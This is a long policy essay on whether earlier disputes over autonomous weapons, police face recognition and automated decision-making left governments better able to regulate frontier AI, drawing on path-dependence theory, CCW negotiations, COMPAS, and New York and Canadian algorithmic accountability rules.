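# Whether settling narrow AI controversies builds capacity for governing advanced AI

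## The question, its terms, and what would count as an answer

A narrow AI controversy is a public dispute over one use of artificial intelligence rather than over AI systems in general. Since 2013 governments have dealt with three such disputes, over weapons that choose their own targets, face recognition by the police, and automated decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. In the same period developers moved from programs that did one task to general-purpose models that write software and carry out research, and governments began to write rules for those models too. People in AI policy disagree about whether the earlier disputes left governments better able to make and enforce the later rules. Between 2018 and 2021 some researchers argued that the narrow disputes were useful preparation, while others feared that they would use up attention or make the wrong rules hard to change.

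### The three disputes

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning such weapons. States took the matter to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricted arms such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Supporters of a ban hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, and that nobody could clearly be held responsible for its mistakes. Opponents reply that the existing law of war is enough, or that such weapons might hit fewer civilians. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

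Face recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of photographs and returns the most likely matches. Police forces use it to identify suspects and, in some places, to scan passing crowds. Critics point to wrongful arrests after false matches, and to software that makes more errors with darker-skinned people and women. Many add that an accurate system would worry them more, because it would let the police track anyone in public. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own agencies from using the technology. Other cities chose surveillance oversight ordinances, which require the elected council to approve surveillance technology before the police buy or use it.

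The dispute over automated decisions concerns software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or flags benefit claims as suspicious. These systems can reproduce past discrimination, and people they reject often cannot find out why. Lawmakers have responded with algorithmic accountability laws, which require the makers or users of these systems to disclose, assess, audit or justify them. Many rely on an impact assessment, a written examination of the harms a system may do, made before or during its use. Some require a bias audit, which compares a system's results across groups such as sexes or races. Stix and Maas (2021) say in *Bridging the Gap* that publicised incidents have done much to change policy here, and cite the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa selection. In the United States the laws come mostly from states and cities, so they are open to preemption,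 in which national law overrides state or local law.

### Capacity, carry-over and settlement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. "Advanced AI" also includes the more capable systems that people expect to follow. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field, lists a dozen names for such systems, from "strong AI" to "superintelligence". It also includes work on present-day AI by people with no interest in advanced systems, provided that others could draw lessons from that work.

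Lessons are only a small part of what a regulator needs. Governance capacity means the bodies, skilled people, legal powers, methods and political support needed to make and enforce rules. Carry-over happens when an institution, coalition or precedent that a narrow controversy created is later used for frontier AI. For example, it would be carry-over if a state founded an office to check hiring software and later gave that office the job of inspecting frontier models, but not if the state hired new people into a new office for the inspections, even if the two offices looked alike.

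"Settling" a dispute could mean several things. A legislature may ban the disputed use of AI, or a law that allows it on conditions may come into force. States may conclude a treaty. Or the dispute may just end because one side gives up or the public loses interest. A dispute can be settled in one of these senses but not in another, since a council can repeal its ban, officials can leave a law unenforced, and a treaty can lack the states whose weapons matter most. These outcomes also build different amounts of capacity. A flat ban needs hardly any staff, whereas a law that requires yearly audits needs auditors, a standard for them to apply and an office to read the results. Even an unsettled dispute may build capacity, since years of inconclusive talks train diplomats and lawyers. It is quite possible that capacity comes from the arguing rather than from the settlement.

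### Why early rules might last

Both the hope and the fear about narrow disputes assume that early rules outlive the circumstances that produced them. Social scientists call this path dependence. Early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so a framework persists after the reasons for it have gone. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use. Traffic is mixed at first, then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and eventually everyone uses that side. Nobody could have predicted which side would win. It need not be the better one, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse the outcome. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing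 Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He takes from Arthur four sources of lock-in: the cost of setting something up, learning by use, the benefit of doing what others do, and expectations about what they will do next. Under a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, for example, the regulator would have paid for guidance and forms, and employers would have paid to comply. Such spending is usually called a sunk cost. Pierson finds that label unfortunate because economists use it for past spending that should not affect a present choice, whereas this spending continues to yield benefits and any replacement would need a new investment. Officials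 and employers would also learn the routine and become better at it than at any untried alternative.

Some groups gain from a rule and defend it. Firms that sell audits, for example, would have good reason to oppose a new law that made audits unnecessary. Pierson adds political authority, a source of lock-in that Arthur's technologies lack. Whoever holds authority can change the rules to gain more of it, so a small early advantage may widen.

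Pierson argues that all this is stronger in politics than in markets. No competitor replaces a bad regulator, and it is hard to tell which part of a policy failed. Politicians also face voters long before the long-term consequences of their decisions appear. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Many institutions also have decision rules that favour the status quo, and the CCW's consensus rule is an extreme case. Governments can still change course when switching is easy, as Britain did with the metric system.

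### An urn with two balls

In a toy model, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. Red might stand for rules about particular uses of AI, and blue for rules about the models themselves.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so a second red has probability 2/3, and two reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, two blues also have probability 1/3. One of each can happen as red then blue or blue then red, each with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/3. Two tosses of a fair coin would give one head and one tail half the time, so reinforcement makes lopsided results more common. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles down, and every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Non-Linear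 Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) recounts George Pólya's 1931 proof of this result.

Early draws affect the final mix most. Forcing only the first draw to come out red raises the expected final share of red from 50% to about 67%. Forcing only the hundredth, when the urn already holds 101 balls, raises it to about 50.5%. This is the argument for acting early on AI, and it is equally a reason to fear an early mistake.

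Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, criticizes this urn model because only the totals count. Drawing red then blue leaves the same four balls as drawing blue then red, whereas historians usually care a great deal about order. The past can also constrain the present without reinforcement. When money or time is limited, choosing one option can rule out another. Page retells the case of American health insurance, in which wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but not from adding benefits. Employers competed for workers by offering health cover, and a system grew up around it, so a rule about wages unintentionally shaped the governance of medicine.

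In other processes, each outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely. If each draw added a ball of the opposite colour, the urn would tend towards an even mix regardless of the early draws. Page compares this to politics in which one camp's success rouses the other. A ban on police face recognition could likewise strengthen opposition to the next AI rule, in which case settling the narrow dispute would have reduced the capacity to govern advanced AI.

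### Limited attention

The time of legislators and the interest of the public are limits of the kind Page describes. The classic account is by the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, sets out an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed by it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also feels confident of a quick solution.
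3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them profit from the present arrangement.
4. Discouraged, threatened or bored, they lose interest, often just as a newer problem arrives.
5. The issue passes into a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected this of problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and don't stay dramatic for long. Wrongful arrests and unfair refusals of credit seem to fit. The last stage matters most for carry-over because Downs thought that institutions founded at the height of interest almost always survive its decline, and that parts of an old problem may become attached to whichever problem dominates next.

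Downs was reporting an impression, which Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* using 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, so it fell back without returning to its old level. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the five areas leave out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but was about as active afterwards as before. The federal government was also growing for many other reasons. Still, Peters and Hogwood plausibly suggest that once an agency exists, later reformers need not prove again that the problem is the government's business. The agency and its clients can also resist reform.

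In their work on political agendas, Baumgartner and Jones describe American policymaking as long stretches of stability broken by dramatic change when a new problem or a crisis arrives. If they are right, any capacity built by settling a narrow AI dispute might go unused for years and then matter a great deal within months.

### Four channels and a rival explanation

These theories suggest that a narrow controversy could affect rules for frontier AI through four channels: institutions, coalitions, precedents and attention. In each channel, people may have directly reused something from the earlier dispute, merely imitated it, or done neither.

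| Channel | Direct reuse | Mere imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | An existing body, or its staff, takes on frontier models | A government founds a new body on a similar plan |
| Coalitions | The same organisations campaign for frontier rules | New groups copy the older groups' tactics |
| Precedents | A frontier law amends the earlier law or copies its clauses | Drafters borrow a general device, such as the impact assessment |
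| Attention | People whom the earlier dispute drew into AI policy take up frontier risks | Journalists describe frontier risks in the older dispute's terms |

Campaigners against biased hiring software and people who fear losing control of advanced AI often disagree about what matters. They can still form a coalition through an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas, who borrow the idea from constitutional law, credit such agreements with helping to make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They also warn that these agreements may be brittle as AI changes.

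Clear reuse does not settle the harder question of whether the frontier rule would have existed anyway. The main rival explanation is a common cause. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a large shock that could have moved legislators who had never thought about hiring software or police cameras. In that case, the earlier disputes would have come first without contributing anything. A state with a busy legislature and a distrust of technology companies will also tend to pass both kinds of law, whether or not the first contributes to the second.

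The urn shows how hard this is to rule out. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) examines whether a record of personal successes can show that success breeds success. Suppose the urn is replaced with a machine that picks a hidden number p at random between 0 and 1, then produces red with probability p on every draw. Earlier draws now have no influence on later ones. Yet the probability of two reds is the average of p² over all values of p, which is again 1/3, and the probabilities of two blues and of one of each are also 1/3. The paper shows that the match holds for whole sequences, so no statistical test on the draws can tell the two processes apart. If p is a state's appetite for regulation, a finding that states with early narrow laws later passed frontier laws would fit carry-over and a common cause equally well.

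Other kinds of evidence can separate them. A clause copied from one statute into another, or an official who moved between two agencies, shows a connection that a list of dates cannot. Timing also helps, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot explain anything that existed before it. Comparisons with places that wrote frontier rules without having had the earlier dispute are useful too. None of this amounts to an experiment, because nobody can rerun 2019 without San Francisco's ban and see whether later events change.

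## 2013 to 2019: the UN takes up autonomous weapons

Governments have argued over autonomous weapons mainly at the UN, under a 1980 treaty written with mines and incendiary weapons in mind. Everything the dispute had produced by the end of 2019 came before ChatGPT's release.

### How the CCW works

The convention contains only general provisions, such as how states join it and how they can add to it. The bans and restrictions are in separate protocols. There are now five, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. Any member may propose another, and members need not accept every protocol. By July 2023, 126 states had joined the convention, but only 109 had accepted the laser protocol, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

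Deciding by consensus is the custom in Geneva, and the treaty's members wrote it into the GGE's instructions. The treaty itself does not require consensus, so members could in theory vote.

The rule has not always prevented a ban. In October 1995, members adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, which bars states from using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and Switzerland had pressed for a ban since 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical and legal questions. The United States at first opposed a ban and later became a leading supporter, but it insisted that the text cover only weapons built to blind people, not the act of blinding.

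Campaigners against autonomous weapons took this protocol as their model because states had banned blinding lasers before they spread, in the same forum and under the same consensus rule. The comparison probably made their chances look better than they were. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, calls blinding lasers an "exotic niche capability" that states could give up with little military loss.

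### From a report to a mandate

A small group of academics had worried about armed robots for years, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The issue gained political weight in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012), a much larger organisation, published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. The report raised the problem of accountability and argued that these weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. In the same year, as JURIST's *UN concludes first multilateral meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014) notes, the United States became the first country to publish a policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

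A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva expected Human Rights Watch to lead a coalition that included many of its former partners from the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. That largely happened in April 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began with Human Rights Watch as coordinator and drew on people who had worked on the earlier treaties. The campaign is therefore an example of a coalition that outlasted the dispute that created it, although the new dispute was also about weapons.

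In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked the Human Rights Council to support national moratoria on autonomous weapons. Six months later the CCW's members agreed to hold a meeting on the subject. In *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, Gandenberger (2013) describes this as lightning speed by UN standards. The French chair had proposed a discussion of "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. Cuba wanted to delete those two words, Israel and the United States refused, and China then suggested adding "existing" technologies. Members kept the original wording, so it remained unclear whether the talks covered weapons that armies already had.

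By then the campaign had grown to 44 organisations in 22 countries. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, its coordinator, Wareham (2013), asked for a ban on development, production and use, and presented the mandate as a first step towards a sixth protocol.

### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The first meeting, held over four days in May 2014, attracted record attendance, according to UN Geneva (2014). Members met again in 2015 and 2016. All three meetings were informal exchanges on law, ethics and technology, and the chairs reported on them in a personal capacity. Outside the UN, the Future of Life Institute organised a 2015 open letter against an AI arms race, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed.

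In December 2016 the CCW's five-yearly review conference created the GGE. The group was due to meet first in April 2017 if the money was available by March, but it did not meet until November. Any CCW member could attend, as could observer states and non-governmental organisations. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that states deliberately gave the group a broad mandate because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was.

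Under its first chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, the group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on human–machine interaction, which became principle (c). The CCW's members endorsed the full list that November:

- (a) The law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
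- (c) Human–machine interaction, in a form that suits the weapon and the situation, should ensure that any use is lawful.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) States that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- (f) They should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon.
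- (g) Developers should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate forum, and it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

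Much of the list restates obligations that states already had, and the members affirmed it without prejudging later discussions. Article 36 (2019), a group within the campaign, pointed out that a year of work had added just one paragraph. It also objected that France and Germany were presenting the list elsewhere as a political declaration. The German foreign ministry even called the principles "politically binding". Principle (j) matters most for the wider governance of AI, because it committed the talks to not interfering with civilian technology. Many states wanted that assurance, but it made the CCW an unlikely place to write rules for general-purpose models.

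### What the main parties wanted

The United States held that existing law was sufficient and that more accurate attacks could spare civilians. Its delegates thought the phrase "human control" was open to contradictory readings and preferred "human judgement", the term in the Pentagon's directive.

Russia also saw no need for new law and doubted that the subject was ready for discussion. In 2018 it proposed that the group consider only future weapons with advanced AI and leave out the highly automated systems already in service.

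China's position is harder to determine. From April 2018, observers interpreted signals from its diplomats as support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Such a ban would not have restricted China's own military research.

The campaign continued to demand a ban on all three. After Jordan joined in August 2019, 29 states supported the ban, and many more wanted some kind of binding instrument. France and Germany proposed a compromise, a non-binding declaration that might lead to a code of conduct.

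The ICRC was more cautious than the campaign. In 2013 it said it was unclear whether anyone could ever use such weapons lawfully. It later focused the debate on two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. By 2019 it was moving towards a call for new law but had not yet made one. It welcomed the group's report and the added principle (ICRC, 2019).

### Definitions, control and the veto

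Arms control negotiators usually define an object, such as a landmine, and then ban it or limit its numbers. Sauer thinks applying this approach to autonomous weapons was a mistake from the start. Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on its operator.

He prefers to ask who or what performs each step of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it and engaging it. On this view, an autonomous weapon performs all of these steps without human intervention, and such weapons already exist. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area and attacks radar transmitters without supervision, and some defensive guns can fire at incoming missiles on their own.

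Each definition therefore favoured some states over others. Some states called their missile defences "automatic" to keep them out of the debate. India suggested that the ability to learn or to redefine a mission should count as a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, which would exclude most weapons in service. By 2019 delegates broadly agreed to focus on the functions of selecting and engaging targets. At a late-night session that August, however, Russia insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons.

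The phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36 introduced, seemed to let states require control over every attack without first defining a class of weapons. Most governments supported some version of the idea but disagreed about what it required. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), the chair recorded that several delegations wanted operators to be able to intervene after activating a weapon. Others replied that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene.

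Sauer's examples show why it is hard to write a single standard for human control. A frigate at sea might run its missile defences autonomously for a few minutes and still be under human control, because its crew has limited the targets, the time and the place. A tank in a city would need an informed person to trigger every shot.

The United States insisted that the group drop "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report. The report instead used "human–machine interaction", which could describe almost any weapon. Acheson (2019) reports in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that Britain, France and Russia also objected to the older term, although the French armed forces minister had used it approvingly that year. The drafters also cut a warning that biased data could amplify gender and racial bias, a concern also raised in the disputes over face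 recognition and hiring software. Ireland and South Africa asked why the warning had been removed and, according to Acheson, got no proper answer.

Acheson works for a member of the campaign and blames the veto for most of this. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, researchers at a peace institute rather than campaigners, describe a good example of how the veto worked. Almost every state wanted the group to meet for 30 days over 2020 and 2021. Russia alone held out for 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The members settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021, so Russia got nearly everything it wanted on the timetable without having to block the talks. Russia gave way on another point, and the group's new mandate included the "development" of a framework as well as its consideration.

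The veto let the military powers block a treaty, and they didn't want one because autonomous weapons can react faster than remotely controlled ones and keep working when an enemy jams their communications. States that valued those advantages would probably have stayed out of a treaty even if others had passed one by majority vote.

### Why the campaign did not leave

Earlier campaigners had accepted treaties that some major powers would not join. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, in what became the Ottawa process. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away. The treaty opened for signature in December 1997, and it has almost ended the use and trade of anti-personnel mines, even though several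 major powers never joined. Norway led a similar process that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that both campaigns walked out after one failed attempt at a CCW review conference. The campaign against autonomous weapons threatened to leave in 2019 but stayed. A lack of supporting states cannot fully explain why, because more states supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2019 than the 25 that had backed a declaration on cluster munitions before Norway took the lead. However, those 25 included several European middle powers. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin argue that a separate process would have needed a "champion state" to lead and pay for it, and none had come forward.

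The campaign also had weaker material than opponents of landmines, who could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, data from field hospitals, and studies that cast doubt on the military value of mines. In 2019 there were no comparable victims of autonomous weapons, and the name "killer robots" drew attention but made the problem sound like science fiction.

Campaigners nevertheless borrowed the central legal argument against mines, that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this objection fails once a machine can tell them apart. They would rest the case on human dignity, since better sensors would not answer the objection that a machine should not decide to kill. Their criticism also applies to carry-over in general, because a coalition that moves to a new issue may bring arguments that suited the last one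 better.

### What existed at the end of 2019

In November 2019 the CCW's members again failed to agree to start work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reported. But six years of talks had produced several things that governments or campaigners could reuse.

The eleven principles were the most visible result, and the GGE used them as the basis of its work in 2020. Two other ideas were arguably more useful outside arms control: defining a system by what it does without human involvement, and asking what makes human control meaningful. Neither depends on the system being a weapon. Principle (g), on assessing risks from design to deployment, also resembles what a regulator might ask of an AI developer. But engineers in many industries already assessed risks this way, so a similar clause in a later AI law would be weak evidence that its drafters borrowed from the principles.

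The talks had also trained people. More than 80 member states took part in 2018, alongside lawyers, military officers, computer scientists and engineers. Many of the diplomats had spent years on questions about machine learning, testing and accountability that few of their colleagues had reason to study. Diplomats change posts often, so some will have taken that knowledge from Geneva to other posts, where it may have been more useful.

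The campaign had grown to about 160 organisations in 66 countries by May 2020. Most were humanitarian and disarmament groups with no obvious reason to take an interest in general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, however, had interests well beyond weapons. It was not formally a member, but it shared the campaign's aims and attended the GGE in 2018.

The forum was the hardest of these to adapt. The GGE was much less secure than the American agencies that Peters and Hogwood studied, since it met for only a week or two a year and depended on its members to renew its mandate and pay their dues. It had no inspectors or enforcement powers, and any state it might have inspected could have blocked their creation.

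## 2016 to 2025: the first laws on automated decisions, and how they were enforced

Governments could regulate automated decisions without the consent of other countries such as Russia. By 2019, city councillors in New York and officials in Ottawa had made rules for software that their own departments were already running. In practice, they often didn't know what software was in use, and they had few people to check it.

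### COMPAS and the meaning of bias

The dispute became widely known through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they arrive in jail, and the software turns their answers into risk scores. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, called the program biased against Black people. The reporters had compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The program predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time, but among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people high-risk more often than white people.

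In *Response to ProPublica*, the vendor, Northpointe (later renamed equivant), reanalysed the data and rejected the charge of bias. According to the legal scholar Hamilton's summary, the company argued that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both races.

The vendor and ProPublica could both cite true figures. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software rates 50 people in A high-risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. A high-risk rating is then right 60% of the time in both groups, which is the vendor's point. But the software wrongly rates as high-risk 20 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend (40%) and only 8 of the 80 in B (10%), and ProPublica objected to this kind of gap. The software misses 40% of the reoffenders in each group, so the gap comes entirely from the different rates of reoffending. When those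 rates differ, no score can be equal across the groups on all three measures unless its high-risk ratings are never wrong.

ProPublica's reporters insisted in their *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they had accounted for the difference in reoffending rates. More statistics could not have ended the argument, because it was about which mistakes matter most. Lawmakers who order a test for bias therefore have to choose a measure or let the tester choose one.

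### New York City tries to find out what it uses

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and to let the public test it. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents who asked how agencies reached their decisions.

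*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history by researchers and campaigners who followed the process closely, describes how little of the bill survived. City officials told a hearing that the bill might be unworkable, could expose city systems to attack, and might let people game the software once they understood it. A later draft replaced source code disclosure with a public list of systems. By December negotiators had removed every disclosure duty and left only a task force to advise the city. The council never had to vote on disclosing source code. It approved the final version 47 to 0, and the bill became Local Law 49 of 2018.

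The task force had to advise on six matters, including how people could get an explanation of a decision and how the city should test for discrimination. Its 20 members were all volunteers with other jobs, and they had about 18 months to finish. The law gave them no right to see information that was proprietary or whose disclosure might hinder the police.

Task force members spent much of their time on how to define an automated decision system. Local Law 49 covered any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". In its final report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) conceded that this arguably included internet searches, or an employee adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad to avoid excluding important systems, while others feared that agencies would waste time on trivial tools. After months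 of discussion, they gave up on a new definition and proposed a list of questions for ranking systems by importance, such as whether a system uses personal data and whether it could affect someone's liberty or finances.

In April 2019 the task force's chairs told the city council that the city did not plan to list its automated decision systems for the task force or the public, and that members had not yet reviewed any. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder sat on the task force, then compiled its own chart from press reports and public documents. Officials had argued that nobody could list such systems before agreeing on how to define them. The chart makes that argument look weak, because AI Now produced a useful list without a settled definition. After a legal review, members finally saw four examples, from the police, fire, education and transport departments.

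The task force recommended a permanent central body with its own staff, money and expertise, but members could not agree on whether that body should have enforcement powers. Mayor Bill de Blasio released the report in November 2019, together with an order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. According to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019), some former members wished they had accomplished more. A city spokesperson quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* instead stressed the "overwhelming consensus" behind the task force's recommendations.

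A week after the report, Councillor Peter Koo revived the idea of a public list with a bill for an annual inventory. The city now publishes one under a later law, Local Law 35. The March 2026 edition had a record number of tools, according to City & State (2026), but the state comptroller's auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own systems. New York took years to get roughly what the second draft of Vacca's bill would have required in 2017.

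*Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, a 2019 paper on data management, predicted that other American cities would soon follow New York with "similar legal frameworks or recommendations". That June, a state senator proposed a statewide task force. But in 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that New York State still had no effective framework for its own agencies' use of AI.

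The campaigners had more to build on than the officials. Before Vacca's bill, some of them were already pressing the New York police to disclose surveillance technology such as face recognition. After the 2017 hearing they recruited researchers and concerned residents, and the enlarged group lobbied the task force for as long as it existed. The campaigners directly reused an existing coalition, although they took it from one narrow dispute to another.

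### Impact assessments in Ottawa and Washington

Canada largely avoided the inventory problem by starting with new systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and an early Government of Canada text applies it to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, except national security systems. A department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change.

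The assessment is a scored questionnaire covering matters such as the system's design, its data and the kind of decision it supports. The version in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the Government of Canada's current version has 65 and 41. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own requirements. Under the Government of Canada's draft guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, systems at level I needed no approval. Those at levels II and III had to go to a government review board, and those at level IV also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

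New York's task force had wanted to rank systems in much this way but ran out of time to design the ranking. Canada's officials began with an imperfect ranking and kept changing it. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that they revised the assessment's questions, requirements and scoring, and that the departments using it included the federal police and Veterans Affairs. Pierson counts this kind of learning by use among the sources of lock-in, and here it seems to have improved the rule as well as entrenching it.

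The main weakness is that each department answers questions about its own system and has an obvious interest in a low score. GCcollab's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper for officials and outsiders, lists other problems, including the directive's scope, its provisions for peer review and explanation, and the timing of publication. The directive also binds only the federal government, which can give orders to its own departments far more easily than to a company.

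Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the US Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, and sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to require large companies to assess software that makes important decisions about people. Later versions added a public register and a technology bureau within the commission. Congress passed none of these bills. If it had passed the 2022 version promptly, the FTC could have had specialist staff and the legal authority to demand assessments at about the time of ChatGPT's release.

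In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still described states and cities as working out their own approaches without a comprehensive national law. New York City's hiring law placed assessment duties on private organisations earlier than Colorado's 2024 AI law and the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but it was narrower.

### How a Local Law 144 audit works

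The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. It applies to software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software have three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must hire an independent auditor to test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on a website, and tell candidates that they use the software and which characteristics it assesses. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

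The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. Under a long-standing guideline in US employment practice, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool in this example would have to select 32 women to reach 0.80.

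When a tool scores every candidate and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.82. That looks acceptable, but an employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers might still interview only men.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.70, but it breaks the law if it uses a tool without an audit, even if the tool would score 0.95. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose candidates at random would be useless, yet its ratio would be close to 1. In the terms of the COMPAS dispute, the city chose a measure that doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well. Employers rarely know this about people they rejected, so the choice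 was sensible for a first law, but the measure leaves out much of what people mean by fairness.

The city's rules leave a good deal to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, points out that the rules do not settle how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may exclude some historical data if the report discloses the exclusion. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found further problems with the metrics, the reliability of the data and the range of people covered. Both work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that built software to help employers comply, so they are part of the industry that the law created.

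### Few published audits, and few checks

For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

Wright's team could not tell how many of the employers without a published audit, more than 95% of the total, had broken the law. The law applies only if software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one factor among several may not need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and it doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.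 A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer had no such tool, had one that fell outside the law, or was ignoring the law. Wright's team used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which of these is true.

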